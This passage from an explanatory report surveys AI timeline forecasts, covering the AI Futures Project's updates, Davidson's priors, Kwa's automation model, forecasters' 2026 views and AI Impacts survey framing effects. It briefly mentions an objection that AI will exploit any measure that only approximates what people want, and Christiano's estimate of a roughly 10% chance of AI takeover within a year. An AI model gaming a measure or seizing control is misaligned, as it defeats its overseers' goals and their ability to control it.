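The next two updates moved the dates forward again. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought AC had an even chance of arriving.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

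Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. They concluded from METR's enlarged test and newly released models that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, not every 5.5 as they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length required for an AC from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

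In August they stopped relying on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knew which length corresponds to an AC. Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now $u_0$, its gain doubles every $d$ months, and an AC corresponds to an uplift of $u^*$, the waiting time is

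$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. That gives $5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21$ months, which puts AC in May 2028. The uplift threshold is easier to defend than a task length, but today's uplift is very uncertain because experiments and self-reports disagree widely.

Another new method used revenue. The leading company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold with every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters extended that relation to the revenue they expected of a company that had just built an AC.

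All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that these people might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Kokotajlo also considered how fast AI had been progressing. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a preliminary figure to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which put progress at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029.

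The August version also assumed that the company could benefit from better software only after a new training run. This change reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff, because new ideas no longer improved the AI researchers immediately.

### The update of 10 November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts far more than the quarterly updates had. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. (Multiplying the effects of the causes gives $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$, slightly less than the 1.8 from adding them.) That put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected SAR to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least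 as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) would exist before 2028.

They compared several ways of getting a date for SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labor uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
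| Extending the extra uplift gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain the loop | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date. The model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and took their median SAR date. In the median of these runs, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, so it only had to improve from there to the level of the best researchers, and AI was already speeding up the research needed to do that.

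The date of SAR also depends on how quickly the speed-up arrived. Many of the surviving runs had almost no speed-up in the spring, then a very steep rise. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the remaining runs climbed more gently and reached SAR later.

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had put less than 4% probability on a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. A rough calculation shows why. His August figures put coding uplift at 2, rising to about 2.5 by November. By Cotra's method, a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress requires a labor uplift of about 4 to 6 across all research work, not only coding. A run of the model could reach 1.7 only with much higher uplift, much better taste or a much weaker bottleneck from experiments than Kokotajlo thought likely. Lifland and colleagues tested changes to the model's inputs and structure but could not settle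 on an explanation.

That makes February 2027 a fragile date. If one of the model's inputs was wrong, filtering is a reasonable correction, because the surviving runs use more realistic values. But if something outside the model caused the speed-up, the surviving runs match METR's number for the wrong reason, and their later course is weak evidence of what will happen next.

Filtering also treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose, for illustration, that METR is five times as likely to report such a speed-up when it is real as when it isn't. Someone who started from the model's 4% should then put the probability that the speed-up is real at only about 17%. Lifland and colleagues evidently trusted METR's report more than that, and their model less. The simpler extrapolations also support their case for 2027, although most of these use the same evidence from Anthropic.

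Cotra reached a similar view without the model. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### Objections to a date in 2027

Economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that computing power for experiments probably explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI labor does. This is consistent with METR's findings, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

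In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the trend growth rate of computing power for experiments would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That would leave a factor of 2 / 1.24 ≈ 1.6 of METR's doubling unexplained, so this example only slightly reduces AI's possible share. The objection matters more for the forecast, because a company cannot keep moving chips from other uses to experiments indefinitely. An acceleration that depended on this would slow down once there were no more chips to move.

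Tadepalli also doubts that AI labor could have grown as much as the forecast requires. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, the same model implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, than lose its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

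These answers come from a different company, and they compare new AI with older AI, so they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift unless Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI in using AI for research.

Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier is weaker evidence in the same direction. Tadepalli notes that DeepMind's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic, yet its newest models have nearly caught up with the best public models. If a lead in automated research were already decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. But its rivals may have much better models that they haven't released.

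The step from SAR to TED-AI needs separate evidence. Many people who expect a long wait for TED-AI accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but think progress in other fields will depend on data that AI companies have to collect from the outside world. METR studied only AI research at one company, so its report is a reason to expect SAR sooner but gives these people little reason to expect TED-AI soon afterwards.

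## How much does the date depend on when breakthroughs come?

One reason to expect a long wait is that current AI may lack something that more chips and training can't supply. The usual example is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as an employee does. If that requires a new idea, trend lines can't show when the idea will come. A forecaster can still estimate the hazard rate, which is the chance that the idea comes in the next year, given that it hasn't come already. Changing this rate by a few percentage points can move a forecast by decades.

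### Forecasting from a record of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to forecast AGI without considering how good AI already was. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. The question was what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

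The simplest answer comes from the mathematician Laplace, whose rule puts the chance of success after $T$ failures at $1/(T+2)$. After 64 years of failure that is 1/66 for the next year, and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036. But the same rule implies that the founders of the field should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Davidson replaced the starting 50% with a chance $p$ based on how long other ambitious projects have taken. After $T$ years without success, the chance in the next year is

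$$\frac{1}{1/p + T}.$$

Davidson's central value for $p$ is 1/300. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364, or 0.27%. To get the chance over sixteen years, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Nearly everything cancels:

$$\frac{363}{364}\times\frac{364}{365}\times\cdots\times\frac{378}{379} = \frac{363}{379} \approx 0.958.$$

That leaves about 4% for AGI by the end of 2036. Six more years without AGI reduce it to $1 - 369/379$, or 2.6%.

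Sixty-four years of failure cut the yearly chance by less than a fifth, from 0.33% to 0.27%. Someone who expected a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. The formula also assumes that the forecaster has little confidence in the initial estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), 100 failures halve a chance of 1/100 to 1/200. If the forecaster were much more confident in the estimate at the start, the same failures would lower it only to 1/110.

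The result therefore depends mostly on $p$, and there is little evidence for its value. Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to develop, along with other comparisons, but called all these arguments fairly weak and used a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for $p$. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that the method may count the same failures twice, since people know AGI is very ambitious partly because 65 years of work had not produced it. In the discussion under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), Davidson replied that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, but conceded that hindsight might have made his range too low.

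### Counting effort instead of years

A year should count for more when a thousand people work on a problem than when ten do. Davidson therefore also treated each 1% increase in total researcher-years spent on AI as one attempt. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each calendar year contained about two and a half times as many attempts as a year in a typical field. The 64 past years then count as 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The same cancellation as before gives a probability of $1 - 458/498$, or 8%.

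If each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system counts as an attempt, even more attempts lie in the future. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036 and the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. This version also gives half its weight to calculations that start counting attempts only from when computers became roughly comparable to a brain, which excludes most past failures.

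| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

After averaging the three and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

AGI might also need several breakthroughs instead of one. Davidson modeled this by giving each breakthrough its own probability and multiplying them. With four breakthroughs and the same 25% chance of success within a century as in the basic version, the chance of having all four in the first ten years is only about 0.1%, compared with 3% in the basic version. But the chance of finishing between 2021 and 2036 is 6% instead of 4%, because the isolated forecaster can't rule out that three of the four breakthroughs have already happened by then.

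Forecasters today have evidence that this method leaves out. Davidson warned in 2021 that its near-term figures were probably too high, because the AI of the time was nowhere near AGI. Leaving out what AI can do now makes the figures too low. The method is still useful for the part of a forecast that trends can't cover.

### When one insight may be missing

Suppose a forecaster thinks current methods might be enough for some milestone, such as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), but isn't sure. With probability $q$ they are enough, and the milestone arrives in 2028. If they aren't, it has to wait for an insight, which has the same chance $h$ of arriving in each year after 2028. The probability that the milestone has arrived $t$ years after the end of 2028 is

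$$P(t) = q + (1-q)\left[1-(1-h)^t\right].$$

If $q$ is 0.6, the median is 2028 whatever the hazard rate, because more than half the probability falls in that year. If $q$ is below 0.5, setting $P(t)$ to one half gives

$$t = \frac{\ln\left[2(1-q)\right]}{-\ln(1-h)}.$$

With $q = 0.3$ and a hazard rate of 5% a year, $t$ is 6.6 years. At 2% a year it is 16.7.

| Chance that current methods are enough | Median if $h$ = 10% | $h$ = 5% | $h$ = 2% |
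|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 45% | 2029 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 40% | 2030 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 30% | 2032 | 2035 | 2045 |
| 20% | 2033 | 2038 | 2052 |

The median can jump when the evidence has barely moved. One disappointing model might lower a forecaster's probability that current methods are enough from 55% to 40%, since that change requires evidence less than twice as likely if those methods fall short as if they are enough. At a hazard rate of 2%, this modest change moves the forecaster's median by ten years. A drop from 90% to 60% takes much stronger evidence but doesn't change the median at all. The 10% date stays at 2028 in every row, so someone preparing for an early arrival would do the same thing throughout.

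In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all put the date by which they saw a 10% chance of an Automated Coder (AC) between January and June 2027. Their 90% dates, which Lifland and colleagues also give, were spread over forty years, with Kokotajlo's in April 2030, Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070. They therefore disagreed mainly about how long an AC might take if it didn't come soon.

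There isn't much to base the hazard rate on. Davidson's 75-year median was for whole technologies. If it also applied to a single insight, the rate would be about 0.9% a year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and reasoning models followed in 2024. If those two are the right kind of insight, they suggest roughly one every seven years, or 14% a year. That estimate rests on two examples chosen with hindsight, and the next insight could be harder.

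AI may also raise the hazard rate by speeding up the search for ideas. A rate of 5% could become 10% or more, which would at least halve the expected wait. Much of the current disagreement is about whether AI can speed up this search.

### A simpler model of automated research

Models built on trends do not usually mention breakthroughs, but they contain an assumption about them. Kwa's model, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), is small enough to show where. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Software efficiency $S$ grows according to

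$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta},$$

where $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is computing power and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that are left, so when AI does 99% of them the same staff goes a hundred times as far. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ describe how much labor and computing power help, and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. The share $f$ depends on effective compute, $CS$:

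$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{CS}{E}\right)^{v}.$$

$E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ describes how readily better AI turns into more automation.

We can get close to Kwa's date by hand. He assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026. Taking the middle of that range, $f/(1-f)$ was 0.6. At 99% automation it is 99, or 165 times as much. In the middle of his range for $v$, which is about 1/2.85, effective compute has to grow by $165^{2.85}$, or about two million times. He put the growth of software efficiency at fivefold a year and of computing power at 2.6-fold, which makes 13-fold together, and 13-fold growth takes 5.7 years to reach two million. That gives late 2031. In the full model automation speeds up the research, but ideas get harder to find and computing power grows more slowly after 2029, and the median comes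 out in 2032. (Kwa gives it as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.)

Kwa deliberately made several conservative choices. For example, AI never automates all the work, and doing more of one task never makes up for a shortage of another. But the Cobb-Douglas rule for combining labor with computing power tends to make the date earlier. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year. He is more confident that every sensible model will put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Even with $\beta$ at 0.9, which makes ideas much harder to find, 99% automation comes in 2034. To get a date after 2036, he would need both a high $\beta$ and slow automation.

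Kwa uses "a wall" to mean that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new things worth spending computing power on. So the fivefold yearly growth in software efficiency already includes breakthroughs, and the model assumes they will keep coming often enough to support further progress. Kwa's reason is that companies have already found several new uses for computing power in turn, including larger training runs, reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer. He thinks one or two more could be enough. The 2032 forecast still depends on new ideas continuing to arrive, and someone who doubts that they will should add a later branch, as in the example above.

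### One parameter, two decades

Kwa built the simpler model partly because the AI Futures Model was so sensitive to one input, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Kwa says changing this input could move the date of an AC from 2028 to 2049.

Small changes in how long each doubling takes compound quickly. In spring 2026 the working-year threshold was 9.3 doublings away, or 40 months at a constant 4.3 months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to 27 months, and if each takes 10% longer, it rises to 61. The gap is wider for longer tasks. If doublings keep shortening by 10%, the horizon reaches any length within 43 months, but if they lengthen, a very long horizon can be decades away.

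We can't tell from the measurements which is right, because ten doublings of noisy data fit a slightly bending curve about as well as a straight line. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that people disagree strongly about this input, which can lead to vastly different predictions. This is partly why they added forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue. They expect uplift to speed up somewhat too, but the date depends much less on that speedup.

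### What the forecasters of autumn 2026 disagree about

In October and November 2026, several well-known people published dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained his change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He then interviewed Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, for *Paul Christiano* (2026), and brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In October the Free Press Journal reported the view of DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and in November Digg reported the view of DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

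| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | within two to three years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | about 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
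| Mowshowitz | SAR | under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | the same | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation | median of 2040 |

Some of these people are dating different events. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a low bar, while Hassabis sets a high one and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. An AI could do most office work and still fail that test, so Legg and Hassabis may expect much the same future. Mowshowitz lists six events that people call "timelines", from the arrival of a capability to the point where human decisions no longer matter. Christiano gives a probability of one in three rather than a median, and that probability is compatible with a median in 2028 or in 2035.

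Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree about the same event. Erdil doubts that better software can sustain the feedback loop without more chips and real-world data. An explosion requires the loop to continue through many factors of ten before it runs out, and he thinks the evidence that it will is too weak to make an explosion likely within three years. Kokotajlo accepts that current AI has serious limitations, such as needing far more data than people do to learn the same thing. But he expects AI companies to automate AI research first, probably in 2027, and the limitations to disappear soon afterwards.

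The two-branch formula shows how small this disagreement is. If we treat Erdil's two forecasts as being about one event, a 20% chance by the end of 2028 and a median of 2040 imply a hazard rate of about 4% a year in between. Raise the 20% to 55%, leave the hazard rate alone, and the median falls to 2028. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed in the discussion that their probabilities were not hugely different. (The comparison is rough. If full automation includes physical work, it also needs robots, and for 2027 Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at about human speed.)

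### Can AI find the missing ideas?

Patel spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them much less useful than their test scores suggest, and he still thinks so. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. The automated researchers would then invent continual learning, among other things.

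Patel's main evidence is mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to. They care whether a change makes models better, so trying huge numbers of ideas is more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because its parts already existed. If insights are like that, the hazard rate depends mostly on how many people or AIs are looking, and automation would raise it a lot.

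Cindy Wu objected on X that the hard part is defining what to measure, since AI will exploit any measure that only approximates what people want. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also paid for a study of language-model training from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures. Researchers improved the data mainly by filtering it and generating synthetic text, which requires no expertise outside AI research.

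This is a good argument when gains show up in a short experiment, but a weaker one for continual learning. Finding out whether an AI gets better at a job over six months may take six months, no matter how many AI researchers work on it. Testing the AI on a video game that takes an afternoon to learn is only a partial substitute.

Christiano also relies on automated research. In the passages that *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes, his main short-term worry is that automation will rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of the labor that goes into AI. He sees a substantial chance that this will happen quickly but does not expect it to. Mowshowitz's view is similar. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing near a SAR existed by the end of 2028, and he thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report on Anthropic. He thinks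 much of the report confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, so people who changed their dates sharply in November should have moved sooner. In the two-branch example, someone who starts just below 50% makes this kind of sharp change.

### A deliberate slowdown

Most of these dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts are explicitly for development that goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kwa and Mowshowitz also exclude a deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year applies only "if we do not slow". He also puts the risk of AI taking over within a year at nearer 10% than 1%, but says it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went at full speed. So he evidently gives a slowdown some weight, and his overall chance of superintelligence within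 a year should be lower than one in three.

A slowdown is a real possibility. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, and the AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out what he thinks AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own (described in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*).

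Even a modest chance of a slowdown can change the median. The forecaster who gives current methods a 60% chance of being enough, with a hazard rate of 5% otherwise, might also see a one-in-four chance that governments or companies slow development enough to delay the 2028 arrival to 2031. The probability of arrival by the end of 2028 then falls from 60% to 45%, and the median moves to 2031.

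## What do AI researchers say, and how much does the wording change it?

The forecasters who publish dates for an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher are a small group, and many of them read one another's work. Surveys of AI researchers draw on thousands of people who build the technology but rarely forecast it. In October 2023, the researchers' aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), but every occupation only by 2116 (full automation of labor, or FAOL). The two should arrive at about the same time, so the 69-year gap suggests that the forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded.

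### Who took part

The research group AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues compare the first three. In 2016 and 2022 they invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778.

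About 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and the rate in 2016 was somewhat higher. For comparison, AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, AI Impacts wrote to each researcher individually, offered $50, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

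Some groups still answered less often than others. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and Grace and colleagues found that these researchers expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore probably give a slightly earlier date. Well-cited researchers were also less likely to respond, but their forecasts did not differ significantly from other people's.

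A more serious limitation is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Most answers are quick judgments by people who know the technology well, made during a survey that takes about 15 minutes.

### The dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
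| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the next survey. ChatGPT came out during those months. The 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to the full sample's, so the addition of new conferences to the survey doesn't explain the change.

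Both surveys also asked respondents when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. On average, these dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If respondents had based their HLMI dates on the tasks AI still couldn't do, the two kinds of forecast should have moved by more similar amounts. The larger shift in HLMI dates may instead reflect a changed impression of overall AI progress.

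The dates for FAOL are less stable, partly because fewer people answered and partly because the group's probability curve is so flat that it takes more than 700 years to rise from 50% to 80%. If everyone lowered their probabilities by five percentage points, the 50% date could easily move by a decade or more. The rise from 2138 to 2164 and the fall to 2116 are therefore weak evidence that opinions changed.

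### Would automated research make progress ten times faster?

The surveys asked whether an acceleration would follow once AI was good enough, and none asked when it would begin. In 2023, about 300 people judged the argument that a feedback loop from automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer was "about even chance", the same as in 2016 and 2022.

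The responses behind that median leaned toward doubt. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 29% of respondents found the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it an about even chance, and 47% found it unlikely or quite unlikely. The argument is also only that the loop *could* have this effect, so a respondent could accept it without expecting a tenfold speed-up.

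Other respondents answered a more direct question. Assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, they estimated the chance that it would then dramatically increase the pace of technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten.

| After HLMI arrives | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress | 20% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

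These are medians from 2023. The 2016 medians were the same, except that the 60% was 50%. The typical respondent thought a tenfold acceleration of technology would probably follow HLMI, but not quickly.

Combining these answers with the dates for HLMI gives a very rough date for the acceleration. The group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If the chance of a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of HLMI is 80%, the cases where HLMI arrives by 2047 give a 40% chance of a speed-up by 2077. Cases where HLMI arrives later add to this, so the chance reaches 50% around 2080. The calculation mixes medians with averages and combines answers from different people, so it could easily be wrong by decades.

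It also measures time from HLMI, but an acceleration could begin before machines can do everything. AI seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic while it still couldn't do most jobs. The survey question closest to automated AI research was when AI could, without further help, take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The group's 50% date was 2042, which was 19 years away and only five years before HLMI. The 50% date for replicating a published study was 12 years away. Respondents therefore seem to have expected AI to master AI research only shortly before it mastered everything else, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI to master AI research first and then use it to develop the other abilities.

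Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of several inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they are right, adding a huge number of AI researchers without more computing power would help less than it does in models with a strong feedback loop. But so many respondents answered that halving an input would have made no difference, or would have wiped out all progress, that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

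Results from longer conversations are similar. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, all but two participants, who disliked the term, were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural result of automating AI research. Participants disagreed widely about when an explosion would happen and how fast it would be.

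### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Grace and colleagues asked every question about timing in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Other questions used 50 years instead of 40. The difference was a mistake in the first survey that later surveys kept for consistency.

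In 2023, respondents who supplied years put the 50% date for HLMI in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the thirteen-year shift since 2022, and respondents who supplied years gave the earlier date in all three surveys.

Fitting curves to the answers did not create this effect. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers, and the medians differ by a factor of two as well:

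| | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a 10% chance | 5 years | 40 years |
| Median wait for a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Median wait for a 90% chance | 50 years | 100 years |
| Median chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Median chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Median chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The top half of the table comes from a random half of the respondents, and the bottom half comes from the rest. The typical person in the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical person in the second group gave it a 50% chance within 40. Depending on the question, a typical AI researcher gives a 50%, 30% or 2% chance that machines will match people at everything within 20 years.

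Grace and colleagues don't know why the framings differ. One possibility is that people asked for probabilities treat the years offered as a guide to the plausible range and spread their answers across it, which would fit the median answers of 10%, 30% and 50%. To test this, a survey could offer half the respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead. If they still answered 10%, 30% and 50%, the forecast would depend on which years the survey offered. People asked for years may choose round numbers within a working life, which would fit the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. A survey could test this by asking for calendar years instead of a number of years from now and checking whether the answers stay the same.

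The way a question is asked can sway people this much. Grace and colleagues cite a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included examples of unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, but in 2023, 196 of them gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

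A more ambitious test would check which framing predicts better. The surveys include dozens of narrow tasks, some of which AI has already done, so researchers could compare each framing's dates with what happened. But the fixed-probabilities framing gives earlier dates for almost everything, so a few years of faster-than-expected progress would make it look better without showing that it is better in general.

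### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is larger than the effect of framing, and it appears under both framings. It was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two groups should have held nearly the same views.

Only the HLMI question had a preamble that ruled out major disruptions to science, so respondents to the FAOL question may have allowed for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI. The group gave FAOL a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI a little over 50%. If disruptions explained the whole gap, meaning that a disruption always prevented FAOL and FAOL otherwise arrived together with HLMI, the chance of avoiding one would have to be below 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. Respondents must then have thought that a disruption large enough to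 stop AI was more than 60% likely by 2051. Hardly anyone believes that, so the preamble probably explains only a small part of the gap. Adding the same preamble to the FAOL question would show how much it explains.

The questions that came before FAOL may have had a bigger effect. Respondents first said when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do, and gave a date for it. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI question did not follow any questions like these. A survey could ask half the FAOL group for the FAOL date before the questions about specific jobs, and ask half the HLMI group to name an especially hard task before answering. If that half of the HLMI group gave dates closer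 to 2116, naming the task would be the cause. The later date could still be right, since thinking about difficult cases could correct an answer given too quickly.

Physical work is another possible explanation. People who read "every task" may think of desk work, while "every occupation" may make them think of plumbers and nurses. The survey provides some evidence against this. Respondents expected that in 17 years AI would be able to install the wiring in a new house, sooner than they expected HLMI. When they named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). But the wiring question asked only whether a machine could do the job, while FAOL also requires it to be cheaper than an electrician. A survey could test the explanation by asking separately about every task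 and every job that people do at a computer. If physical work is the cause, the two dates should be close.

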